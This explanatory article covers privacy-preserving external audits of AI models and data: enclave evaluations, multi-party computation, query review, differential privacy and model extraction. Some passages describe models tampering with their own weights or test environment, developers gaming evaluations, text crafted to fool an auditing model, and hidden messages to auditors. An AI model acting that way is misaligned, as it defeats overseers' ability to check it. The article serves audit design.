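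Without a published score, the evaluation provides limited evidence about Gemini's safety. A published score would also have needed careful interpretation, since MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means "simply that we have not identified critical safety weaknesses". The pilot's contribution is the procedure, which two evaluators completed using material that the owners wanted to protect.

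### Hidden code and approved functions

The list of approved functions in step 6 is needed because both sides' code can contain secrets, but neither side can safely approve a program it has not read. The code that runs a model may reveal the model's design, and the evaluation code may reveal the auditor's methods.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on large programs being made of smaller functions, which are made of still smaller ones. At some level the functions, such as adding two grids of numbers, are too basic to contain trade secrets. Open-source AI libraries such as PyTorch and JAX supply thousands of these functions, and their public code shows which ones only calculate and which ones communicate with other machines.

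The parties can therefore restrict the hidden passages to an allow-list of functions that neither send data out nor write it anywhere it could leave from. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only these functions. It would accept a line that multiplies two matrices, for example, but reject one that opens a network connection.

The same method can hide the evaluator's code from the model's owner, but the allow-list must then be stricter. Because the evaluator receives the output, hidden code could steal some of the weights without a network connection by copying them into the result. Trask and colleagues therefore also exclude functions that could leak the owner's intellectual property, but they do not explain how to identify them. This is difficult because even ordinary arithmetic can encode a secret in a number that looks like a score. Limiting the size and format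 of the result would reduce this risk.

A developer could also cheat with harmless functions, for example by replacing every dangerous reply with a refusal, and the code would still pass the check.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The pilot applied this method only partly. Google runs Gemini with some components of its own, and the team decided that rebuilding the model from open-source parts would take too much engineering work. The parties therefore could not inspect all the code or limit all of it to approved functions. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

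AVERI had no complete technical proof that Google's code would keep the prompts inside the enclave. Unchecked code is a realistic risk, as Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's enclaves.

The attestation also had gaps, because outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds and Google's own services verified the report. Google's several roles make all these gaps more serious. Trask and colleagues argue that users can trust an enclave if the cloud provider and the chip maker have too little reason to collude against them. This is plausible when a neutral company hosts the machine. But in the pilot, the prompts had to stay hidden from Google, which owned the model, hosted the enclave, supplied important parts of its software and vouched for the report.

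The pilot therefore protected the two sides unequally. Google took little risk because its weights never had to leave its own cloud. AVERI and Singapore's institute put their prompts on a machine held by Google, the company they were testing. The Intel and NVIDIA hardware still encrypted the data, but Google had physical access to the machine, and enclaves are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks.

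Deliberate theft seems unlikely, though, because Google would have risked the reputation of a security product it sells to other companies just to see one set of benchmark prompts. The enclave is also a clear improvement on an API for preventing accidental leaks, which are probably the more common danger. But the evaluators' protection against a dishonest Google still depended partly on Google. The limits on this protection appear only in the technical paper, not in Isaac and colleagues' announcement, which says that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts.

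A different host would remove the conflict of interest. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, and PySyft allows either party or an outsider to run the enclave. But Google would have to send its secret weights to another company's data center, possibly a competitor's, and trust the enclave as much as AVERI had to in the pilot. No developer sent secret weights to an outside host in the trials described here.

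Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many GPUs, which the largest models need. They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself throughout the test. Standard attestation records software as it loads, and Trask and colleagues also warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave has issued its report.

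### Tests that look inside the model

In all three trials, the evaluators sent prompts to a model and judged its replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues, as Casper and colleagues do, that auditors also need to look inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

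Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Tlaie works, has tried to provide such access through an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the work in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. An auditor can record activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates, or change them to see how this affects the replies. The auditor can also track which specialised parts of the model handle each token and measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. The system restricts and monitors what data leaves the enclave.

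Pour Demain tested this on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. It inspected the model with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that enclave protection added 33–38% to the running time, much more than the 5–7% they consider normal for text generation.

The difference comes mainly from the delay that encryption adds to each command from the processor to the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of commands, but normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The inspection tool has to run its own code at each layer to copy out the activations, and this code does not run during a replay, so the software has to send the commands one by one.

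To confirm this, McCann-Sayles and Verma compared three setups. The times below appear to come from a second model, which they do not name. The last column gives their separate figures for GLM-5.1.

| Setup | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no inspection tool | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% | 6.7% |
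| Individual commands, no inspection tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% | Not given |
| Individual commands with inspection tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Nearly all of the extra time comes from sending the commands individually, which slows the job even without the inspection tool. On an unprotected machine, it raises the time from 0.445 to about 1.6 seconds. With both inspection and protection, the job takes almost five times as long as in ordinary unprotected use. An auditor could usually accept that delay, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to reduce it by sending commands individually only for the layers under inspection.

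The trial shows that inspection tools can run on a very large model in an enclave, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it does not show that a developer would accept the arrangement for secret weights. Activations are also harder to release safely than a test score because they carry detailed information about the model's design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system, with a standard inspection interface and controls on what the auditor can take away. It says that the enclave hardware is ready for regular use but that the inspection layer still has to be built and tested.

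### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing overhead. This is consistent with the 2024 pilot, in which people spent almost 27 of the 28 minutes agreeing on and approving a computation that ran a public model on five rows of public data.

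The 2026 paper does not report how long the lawyers and reviewers needed, so its conclusion rests on the participants' experience. The conclusion also applies to a model that runs on one GPU, and computing could become a serious obstacle again for models that need a large protected cluster.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have deployed. Participants in the 2024 pilot asked for a simpler way to see that an enclave is sound, like the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. Trask and colleagues have adopted this as a long-term goal. With such an icon, the parties might not have to compare hashes by hand, but they would still need to check that the evaluation code does what they want.

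*Auditor in a box* proposes placing an open-source language model inside an enclave as a trusted go-between, which an outside auditor could use, for example, to make repeated checks on an AI company's internal practices. Such a model might also take over some of the code review, since it could read both sides' secrets and report only whether the code follows the agreed rules. But it could overlook a leak, or a party could write code designed to fool it, so people would still need to review the most sensitive parts.

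Later audits should also take less work than the first. If Google and AVERI used the same software for the next Gemini model, matching measurements would show that the software had not changed, and the reviewers would have to read only any new code.

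## What can an auditor ask, and who approves the question?

An auditor can ask any question that both sides can turn into a program with agreed inputs and output. The table sorts these questions by the private data they need and what they return. For each kind, it also shows which of the trials described so far went furthest.

| Query and example | Private inputs | Answer | Suitable method | Furthest trial |
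|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistic over records:** do approval rates differ between two groups by more than 0.1? | Decisions and group labels | Yes or no, or a number | Multi-party computation, if two organisations hold the data | 1.8 million real job applications, with one company playing both parties |
| **Score on hidden prompts:** what share of these prompts about weapons gets a harmful reply? | Model weights and prompts | A percentage | Secure enclave | A commercial model in 2026 |
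| **Measurement inside a model:** how strongly does an applicant's gender affect the model's hiring advice? | Weights, prompts and measuring code | A score | Enclave with inspection tools | A large model with public weights |
| **Work in the training data:** does the training set contain a near copy of this photograph? | Training set | Yes or no | Zero-knowledge proof about committed data | 1,020 public images of flowers |
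| **Fact about a training run:** did the developer train these weights only on the data it declared? | Training set, weights and record of the run | Yes or no | Zero-knowledge proof of training | Proofs of single training steps |
| **Search of logs:** did the chatbot tell any user how to make a nerve agent last month? | Conversations and search terms | Yes or no, or a count | Language model in an enclave | A prototype with example data |

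Tlaie and Farrell describe several techniques an auditor could request for taking measurements inside a model. Gradients show how strongly each part of an input affects the output, which would answer the table's question about gender. The auditor could also erase the model's internal representation of gender and see whether the advice changes. Neither test requires a copy of the weights, as long as the auditor can run its own code on the model.

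If a company offers no proof about its training data, an auditor can still test for a copyrighted work using membership inference, which relies on models predicting text they were trained on better than comparable text they were not. This gives only a statistical estimate, but it doesn't require access to the company's training set.

In a log search, the search term may be secret. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets an auditor fetch an entry from a database without showing the owner which one. Suppose two servers that do not cooperate each hold the insurer's six decisions (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor picks a random set of claims, say 1, 3 and 4, and sends this list to one server and the same list without claim 4 to the other. (If the random set had lacked claim 4, the auditor would have added it to the second list.) Each server adds up the listed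 decisions modulo 2. The first returns 0 and the second returns 1, and the auditor adds these to get 1, the fourth decision. Each server receives only one list, which is random on its own, so neither can tell which claim the auditor wanted.

PIR protects the auditor but not the owner, since the auditor could fetch any record. It also finds records by position, whereas an auditor searching chat logs usually needs to search by meaning. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model in an enclave reads every record in a fixed order and takes notes on the relevant ones, so the machine's operator cannot tell which records are relevant. An observer who saw which records were opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time with an ordinary search tool, but only 5% of the time with the full scan. However,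 the running time grows with the number of records, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000, which is far fewer than the number of conversations a popular chatbot has in a day.

### Proposing a question

Auditors seldom know at the start exactly which program to run, because they have not seen the data. OpenMined's PySyft software therefore lets them propose questions one at a time. One round of the insurer's audit could go as follows.

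1. The insurer and the agency load their records onto servers they control. They give the auditor mock data, which consists of invented claims in the same format.
2. The auditor writes a program that compares the approval rates, tests it on the mock data, and submits it with an explanation.
3. Staff at the insurer and the agency read the program and approve or reject it.
4. If both approve, the program runs on the real records, either on secret shares or in an enclave.
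5. The auditor receives the answer "yes".
6. The auditor proposes a follow-up question, such as whether the gap also exists among small claims, and the process starts again.

OpenMined contrasts this process with a conventional API, which offers a fixed set of functions. If every auditor has a different question, the owner must keep paying engineers to add more functions. With PySyft, the auditor writes the new code and the owner only has to review it. If several organisations hold the data, each has a veto.

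### An audit of video recommendations

In 2023, four outside researchers used this process to audit the French video platform Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. The project belonged to the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand.

Dailymotion put 10 million recommendation records on a secure server and gave researchers mock data. Beers and Toner explain that the researchers proposed to examine whether the platform's algorithms amplify suggestive videos. The researchers submitted their code with a description of the analysis, and Dailymotion reviewed the submission before letting the code run. They found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

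*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed results for Dailymotion's three algorithms. The main one handled 77% of the traffic and recommended videos of every level of suggestiveness. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5 on Dailymotion's scale, which combines signs of violence and sexual content. Wagh and colleagues suspect that the company separated the content deliberately, to satisfy advertisers or regulators. The main algorithm's recommendations were also concentrated, with 75% going to the top 10% of videos, compared with about 25% for the top 10% on LinkedIn.

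The audit shows that a company may let outsiders query its production data if it controls the process. But the protection was one-sided, because Dailymotion's staff read every query and the code ran on a single server without multi-party computation. The researchers also relied on the company's own measure of suggestiveness. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists questions about job adverts, suggestive videos and the fairness of recommendations, although the Christchurch Call's main concern is terrorist content.

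The LinkedIn audit shows why follow-up questions matter. According to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, the data covered about 70 million sessions and recorded the top post in the user's feed in each one. LinkedIn required random noise in the answers and limited how much each query could reveal. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data and had few extreme values. Programs that worked on the mock data had problems with the real records, and the researchers needed further queries to learn what those records looked like.

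Wagh and colleagues' main published result was that posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of US jobs would suggest. They present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias, but it may only reflect who uses LinkedIn.

### Questions without a formula

A regulator may want to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. The answer depends on code, database settings and internal documents that differ from one company to the next, so nobody can write a formula for it in advance. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a language model could read the material in place of a trusted person.

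The regulator and the company would agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the model reads the company's code and answers YES only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The system blocks every output except YES and NO. The model must also retain nothing between runs and have no other way to send data out. An enclave can enforce most of this today, but multi-party computation would be far too slow.

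The 2026 auditor-in-a-box prototype runs an open-weight model in an enclave. Its two users sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. A step can be ordinary code or an instruction to the model. Neither user can change the plan without the other's signature.

In one of its sample plans, an AI company wants to check customers' conversations for dangerous requests, and the customers want to be sure that the company searches for nothing else. The company stores the conversations encrypted, and only the enclave has the key. The plan has four steps.

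1. The model checks the company's search instructions against its published monitoring policy.
2. If the instructions comply, the model applies them to the conversations.
3. Ordinary code scans the result for personal details and for groups so small that the result could identify someone.
4. A final check compares the result with the policy, and the company sees it only if it passes.

The parties can also limit the output to one bit, so even a badly mistaken model could reveal only one bit per run. Customers whose conversations were previously deleted immediately would still take on some risk, because a flaw in the enclave could expose the stored copies.

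The prototype runs its sample plans from start to finish, but it has not yet handled a real dispute. Agreeing on a plan may be hard, because a small change in wording can change the model's answer, and neither side can test the wording on documents it is not allowed to see.

### When the model is wrong

An enclave can prove which model and instructions produced an answer, but not that the answer is right. Shumailov and colleagues illustrated this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, a thousand small networks of coloured points and asking whether any two connected points had the same colour. A colouring was valid if none did. The model's accuracy was only 35%. Of the colourings it classified as valid, 83% were valid, but it identified only 14% of all the valid ones.

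Current models are much more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance. The experiment is still useful because it showed that the model was better at writing a program to check the colours than at checking them itself. An audit plan should therefore use ordinary code wherever it can and leave only the remaining steps to the model.

Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about short documents. Without safeguards, hostile questions made the models repeat protected details in 57% to 100% of cases. Special training and a second model that checked each answer reduced this to about 1%. With these safeguards, the models scored between 0.62 and 0.80, where 1 means the answer contained exactly the expected words. An audit that allows only YES or NO answers avoids most of the risk of revealing protected details, but free-text answers need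 such safeguards.

Even a low error rate can make a false alarm likely when the model reads many documents. Suppose the model wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, and the enclave outputs YES if the model flags any document. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 harmless documents is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

The prototype's designers propose an appeals process for false alarms. The accused company would have a fixed period to submit more evidence or to propose another question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the model mistook a test database of invented passwords for a real one, the company could submit the script that generated them. The model would consider the appeal inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have signed. A dishonest company might keep resubmitting slightly different evidence until an appeal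 succeeds, so a public ledger would record every rejected appeal.

The designers expect this process to settle almost any dispute, because a wrongly accused company has a strong motive to produce the evidence. But it corrects only false alarms. If the model wrongly answers NO, the company has no reason to appeal and the auditor doesn't know that anything is wrong. The designers suggest making the model more sensitive, which would catch more honest mistakes, and using appeals to deal with the additional false alarms.

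Greater sensitivity helps less against deliberate deception. Because the model is open, a company can practise on its own copy until it finds a text that reliably misleads the model, then hide that text in its documents. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the company would have to worry that the model's answers contained hidden messages to the auditor. One middle option would be to run five models from different makers and release only the majority answer, so that at least three would have to be compromised to send a hidden message.

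### Refusing, narrowing and delaying

In the Dailymotion audit and the auditor-in-a-box prototype, the audited party must approve everything before it runs. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's deployments had all let the owner reject any question.

An owner can also weaken an audit without openly refusing it. It could approve a question about one month of records instead of a year, or provide an API that supports only questions that suit the owner. According to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*, a company with such an API could turn down any other audit as too expensive.

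Letting owners review queries at their own pace, which the case study lists as an advantage, can be a serious drawback for auditors. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the owner took two working days to review each query, a five-day evaluation would allow only two queries.

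Some refusals are legitimate, because a harmless-looking statistic can expose a trade secret and several answers together may reveal an individual record. An audit agreement could still discourage unjustified refusals by setting deadlines for reviews and allowing the auditor to publish the questions the owner rejected.

### Why a protocol cannot force an answer

A party can quit during the computation even after approving the query. Many multi-party protocols therefore provide only security with abort. Under this guarantee, a malicious party cannot read the others' data or make them accept a false answer, but it can stop the run and leave them without an answer. The authentication tags described earlier provide this kind of security.

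If the insurer stops sending messages, the agency is left with random-looking shares and cannot work out the answer from them. No two-party protocol can prevent this. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that, unless most participants are honest, no protocol can guarantee in general that either everyone gets the answer or nobody does.

The auditor should receive the answer before the audited party does. In the insurer's audit, the insurer does not know the result when it sends its final bit to the auditor, so it cannot quit only when the answer is "yes". But suppose the agreement also entitled the insurer to the answer, and the agency sent its bit to the insurer first. The insurer could combine the two bits, see "yes", withhold its own bit, and blame a network failure. The auditor would then receive only the answers that suit the insurer.

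Adding more computing parties can take away the insurer's power to stop a run. The insurer and the agency could split their data into shares held by three independent servers, so that any two servers can finish the calculation. The insurer could still refuse to hand over its shares, but after handing them over, it could no longer stop the audit. However, both organisations would have to trust that no two servers collude.

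Sometimes the parties want a protocol to stop. Wagh and colleagues calculated the average sleep score across a test network of 1,000 participants in about 59 seconds. They programmed the system to abort if fewer than 500 took part, because an average over a small group reveals more about each member.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs cannot force an answer either. Whoever starts an enclave can switch it off, and a company can decline to produce a proof. The auditor will notice the missing answer, but only a contract or a law can impose consequences. For example, a contract could allow one retry after a technical failure and count a second failure as a failed audit.

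### Legal rights and access levels

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to obtain data even if a company objects. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the project concerns systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, the regulator can require the company to provide access.

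The company has 15 days to request a change. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. A private query could be one, because the researcher would get an answer without receiving the records. OpenMined suggests its approach could help platforms comply with the Act.

The Act separately requires regular independent audits of these companies. Tlaie and Farrell note that auditors' rights include access to source code and all relevant data. In Britain, the Online Safety Act gives the communications regulator Ofcom auditing powers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. Beers and Toner recommend legislation as a backstop for important research that companies would otherwise refuse. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency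 Act, which would require social media companies to open internal data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

For AI developers, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to clarify what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
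| AL2 | Some internal values, such as activations | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | Full access, including gradients and retraining | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

An auditor needs only AL1 to score a model on hidden prompts, but needs AL2 or AL3 to take measurements inside it. Charnock and colleagues mention privacy-preserving tools as one way to make AL3 acceptable to developers. The levels are only a proposed vocabulary, so a developer can refuse all three unless it has agreed to one or a law requires one.

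*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also calls for shared access tiers. The study, which Google supported, drew on discussions with 39 experts. It rates the security risks of six kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and matches them with protective measures. If developers and auditors accepted such a list, a developer would find it harder to reject a query by citing security in general terms.

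### Finding out what to ask

A query can only detect a problem that someone has already thought of. An auditor who compares the insurer's two groups of claimants will not discover that employees sometimes overrule the software for favoured customers. To find that out, someone would have to browse the records, read internal messages or talk to staff.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that regulators of online platforms need evidence about a company's policies, the processes it uses to apply them, and the outcomes. Private queries are best suited to measuring outcomes, while studying processes may involve interviewing staff. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators of AI models to receive information about training data, safety measures and the developer's own test results, which would help them spot gaps in the developer's tests and interpret their own findings.

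The write-up of the auditor-in-a-box prototype suggests combining exploration with fixed queries. It gives the example of METR, an evaluation group that has placed one of its testers inside Anthropic. An auditor with such access could study the company's data and code, decide which questions matter, and turn them into plans that the enclave runs regularly. Each plan might release one bit a week. The auditor would return periodically to check that the plans still use the company's real systems and to look for new questions.

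They also acknowledge that some questions require information that the model in the enclave does not have. For example, judging how a company uses its computing power might require knowing how its software assigns work to its chips. An engineer could explain this in an interview, but an auditor limited to approved queries might not realise that the information was missing.

Exploration exposes far more than a private query does, and the company again has to rely on confidentiality agreements and the auditor's good character. So it is reasonable to let a few carefully vetted people explore, and to use private queries for routine checks and for auditors the company trusts less.

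## How much do the answers themselves give away?

Multi-party computation hides everything except the answer, so anything people can work out from the answer needs separate protection. Suppose the auditor asks how many of the six claims the insurer approved and gets 3. The auditor then asks the same question about every claim except claim 4 and gets 2. The difference is 1, so the insurer approved claim 4.

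This trick, called a differencing attack, works however well the protocol hides the records. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that encrypting the data does not help, because the database leaks information through its correct answers. A minimum group size does not help either. If every question has to cover at least 500 people, the auditor can ask for the average value across 501 people, then across 500 of them, and calculate the value for the person left out.

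The questions need not form such an obvious pair. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives a pattern of three totals that also fits the insurer's claims:

- The insurer approved one of claims 1, 3 and 5.
- It approved one of claims 2 and 5.
- It approved one of claims 2 and 3.

Claims 3 and 5 must have had the same outcome, since each had the opposite outcome to claim 2. If the insurer had approved both, the total for claims 1, 3 and 5 would have been at least 2, but it was 1. The insurer therefore refused both and approved claims 1 and 2. These four decisions can be worked out from three totals, even though each total covers more than one person.

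### Reconstructing a whole database

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many answers that are too accurate reveal nearly the whole database, even if every answer contains some error.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. A database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether the insurer approved their claim. The attacker asks for the number of approvals in every possible subset of people, and each answer is wrong by at most *αn*. The attacker then looks for any list of decisions that fits all the answers to within that error.

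That list is wrong about at most 4*αn* people. If it were wrong about more, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 2*αn* of them, for example by showing refusals where the insurer had approved. One of the attacker's questions covered exactly those people, and the true total and the list's total for that question would differ by more than 2*αn*, so they could not both be within *αn* of the answer. With errors of up to 5% of *n*, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

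This attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions for *n* claims, which is 64 for six but more than 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. A faster version uses random questions, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to *n*, but the errors in the answers must be well below √*n*. For 10,000 claims, the errors must be well below 100, or 1% of the claims.

Some of the same researchers carried out such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them. The US Census Bureau demonstrated the problem on a larger scale in 2018, which led it to add noise to statistics from the 2020 census.

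There is little of this danger when an auditor asks a few dozen questions about a million claims. The risk is greater for small databases and for systems that answer many auditors automatically. A weekly query can even cause a differencing attack by accident if only one new claim arrives between two runs.

### Why a refusal can leak

The staff who approve queries could try to reject any question that would complete an attack, but they may not be able to do so reliably. Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that if auditors can write sufficiently complex queries, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether two of them form a differencing attack.

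Refusals can also reveal secrets. Shmatikov presents an example of Nissim's in which someone asks for the sum of three numbers and then for the largest. Suppose an auditor asks this about three people's insurance payouts, and the sum is $15,000. A gatekeeper looks at the records and refuses any question whose answer would reveal a particular person's payout, so it refuses to give the largest. If the payouts had differed, the largest would have been safe to reveal, because the auditor would not have known who received it. The auditor can therefore infer from the refusal that all three people received $5,000.

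In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. To decide whether to answer, the gatekeeper uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the records. The auditor has the same information and could have predicted the decision, so the auditor learns nothing about the records from a refusal. In the example, once the gatekeeper had revealed the sum, it would always refuse the question about the largest payout, because the three payouts might be equal.

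The drawback is that the gatekeeper refuses many harmless questions. With yes-or-no records, any count could equal the size of the group, which would reveal that the insurer approved everyone in it. Preventing every possible leak would mean refusing every count, so a usable gatekeeper must allow some risk.

Human reviewers can follow the same principle by approving or rejecting a query before anyone runs it on the real records. The auditor-in-a-box prototype has a final check that can withhold a result because of its content, and that check could leak information in the same way as the gatekeeper's refusal.

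### Differential privacy

Adding random noise to the answers avoids having to judge each question separately. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the answer. A randomised calculation *K* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

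When *ε* is 0.1, one person's record can make an answer at most about 1.11 times as likely. When *ε* is 1, the factor is about 2.7. The limit holds whatever else the auditor knows about that person.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, whether or not that smoker took part in it. In an audit, the noise likewise protects individual claimants but does not hide the insurer's overall approval rate, which the insurer may consider its main secret.

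The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to add noise. It draws a random number *x* with probability density (1/2*b*) × *e*<sup>−|*x*|/*b*</sup>, so values near zero are the most likely, and adds it to the true answer. The scale *b* is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by *ε*. One record can change a count by at most 1, so the scale for a count is 1/*ε*. The noise exceeds *t* times the scale in absolute value with probability *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, so it stays within three times the scale about 95% of the time.

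Suppose the insurer has decided 1,000 claims from each group, the group sizes are public, and *ε* is 0.1. The insurer approved 620 claims from group 1 and 610 from group 0, so the true gap in approval rates is 0.01. The noise added to each count has a scale of 10 approvals, or 0.01 of the group.

If the random draws are +7 and −12, the auditor sees 627 and 598 approvals and calculates a gap of 0.029. If they are −7 and +12, it sees 613 and 622, and group 0 appears to do better. The noise in the gap stays within 0.041 in 95% of cases, so the auditor would need a larger group or a larger *ε* to detect a gap of 0.01.

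| Claims per group | *ε* | Noise scale for each count | Noise in the gap, 95% of cases | Can the auditor detect a gap of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 approvals | Up to 0.041 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 approval | Up to 0.0041 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 approvals | Up to 0.0041 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 approvals | Up to 0.041 | No |

*P2NIA* (2025) found the same trade-off when it estimated the demographic parity gap under differential privacy, using 5,000 samples from public datasets. The estimates were accurate for large values of *ε* and became less accurate as *ε* fell. On one dataset, however, they were better than an ordinary black-box audit's at every value of *ε*.

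### Keeping a privacy budget

The values of *ε* add up across questions, so ten questions at 0.1 each use a total of 1. The parties can agree on a limit before the audit and stop when the auditor reaches it. But the two approval counts in the example together use only 0.1, because each claimant belongs to one group and can affect only one count.

Without a budget, the auditor could repeat a question and average the answers. Averaging a hundred answers, each with fresh noise, would reduce the typical error to a tenth of that in a single answer. Storing the first answer and reusing it does not prevent this, because the auditor can reword the question in ways the software does not recognise as equivalent.

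Simple addition often overstates the combined loss. Dwork and Roth calculate that a person whose data is in 10,000 databases, each with an *ε* of 1/801, has a combined loss of at most 1, except with a tiny probability. Adding the values would give about 12.5. Calculating the combined loss requires someone to track all the auditors together, because a regulator and a journalist with separate budgets for the same records could pool their answers.

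The noise must be part of the protected computation. If the insurer chose it, the insurer could pick a number that hid the gap, and an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it. Multi-party computation can generate noise that no participant knows. Gascón and Raykova describe a system for Android phones in which small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the noisy total.

Differential privacy software can fail to provide its guarantee. Dwork and Roth warn that rounding in floating-point arithmetic can make some noisy answers possible for one database and impossible for its neighbour, which destroys the protection. Vendors' claims are also hard to compare. NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use. It has published guidelines for evaluating these claims.

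### Yes-or-no answers

A simpler protection is to release fewer details. If each answer is one bit, *k* answers have at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible combinations, so they reveal at most *k* bits. One answer a week reveals at most 52 bits a year. If the system can also refuse to answer, each week has three possible outcomes, and the maximum rises to about 82 bits.

This protects a large secret well. A model with 400 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 6.4 trillion bits, so copying it at one bit a week would take more than 120 billion years. But six answers are enough to reveal all six of the insurer's decisions, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to measure the gap to within about 0.001. The auditor asks whether the gap exceeds 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range.

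The number of bits also doesn't measure how important they are, since a single bit can reveal whether someone has a disease. An exact yes-or-no answer is not differentially private for any *ε*, because one person's record may push the result across the threshold.

The two protections work well together. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 20 reasons for refusal is most common, and a claim can have several reasons. One claim could affect all 20 counts, so publishing them with an *ε* of 0.1 would require noise with a scale of 200. Dwork and Roth prove that noise with a scale of 10 is enough if the system adds it to each count and releases only the name of the reason with the highest noisy count.

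Limiting the number of questions helps against reconstruction, which takes many answers, but a differencing attack takes only two. A query limit or a minimum group size is therefore best used in addition to noise.

### What answers reveal about a model

An AI company's secrets include the model itself, and an outsider can learn about a model from its answers. The most complete attacks recover the weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) copied small image classifiers using only the labels they returned. The attack looks for inputs on the boundary between two labels. The boundary bends wherever one of the network's units switches on or off, and enough bends from the same unit reveal its weights.

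The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The attackers also knew the architecture and could submit any input, including images unlike anything in the real world.

It is unclear how far the attack extends to larger networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can block it, because the attacker would have to find an input that switches the unit off. Finding one becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

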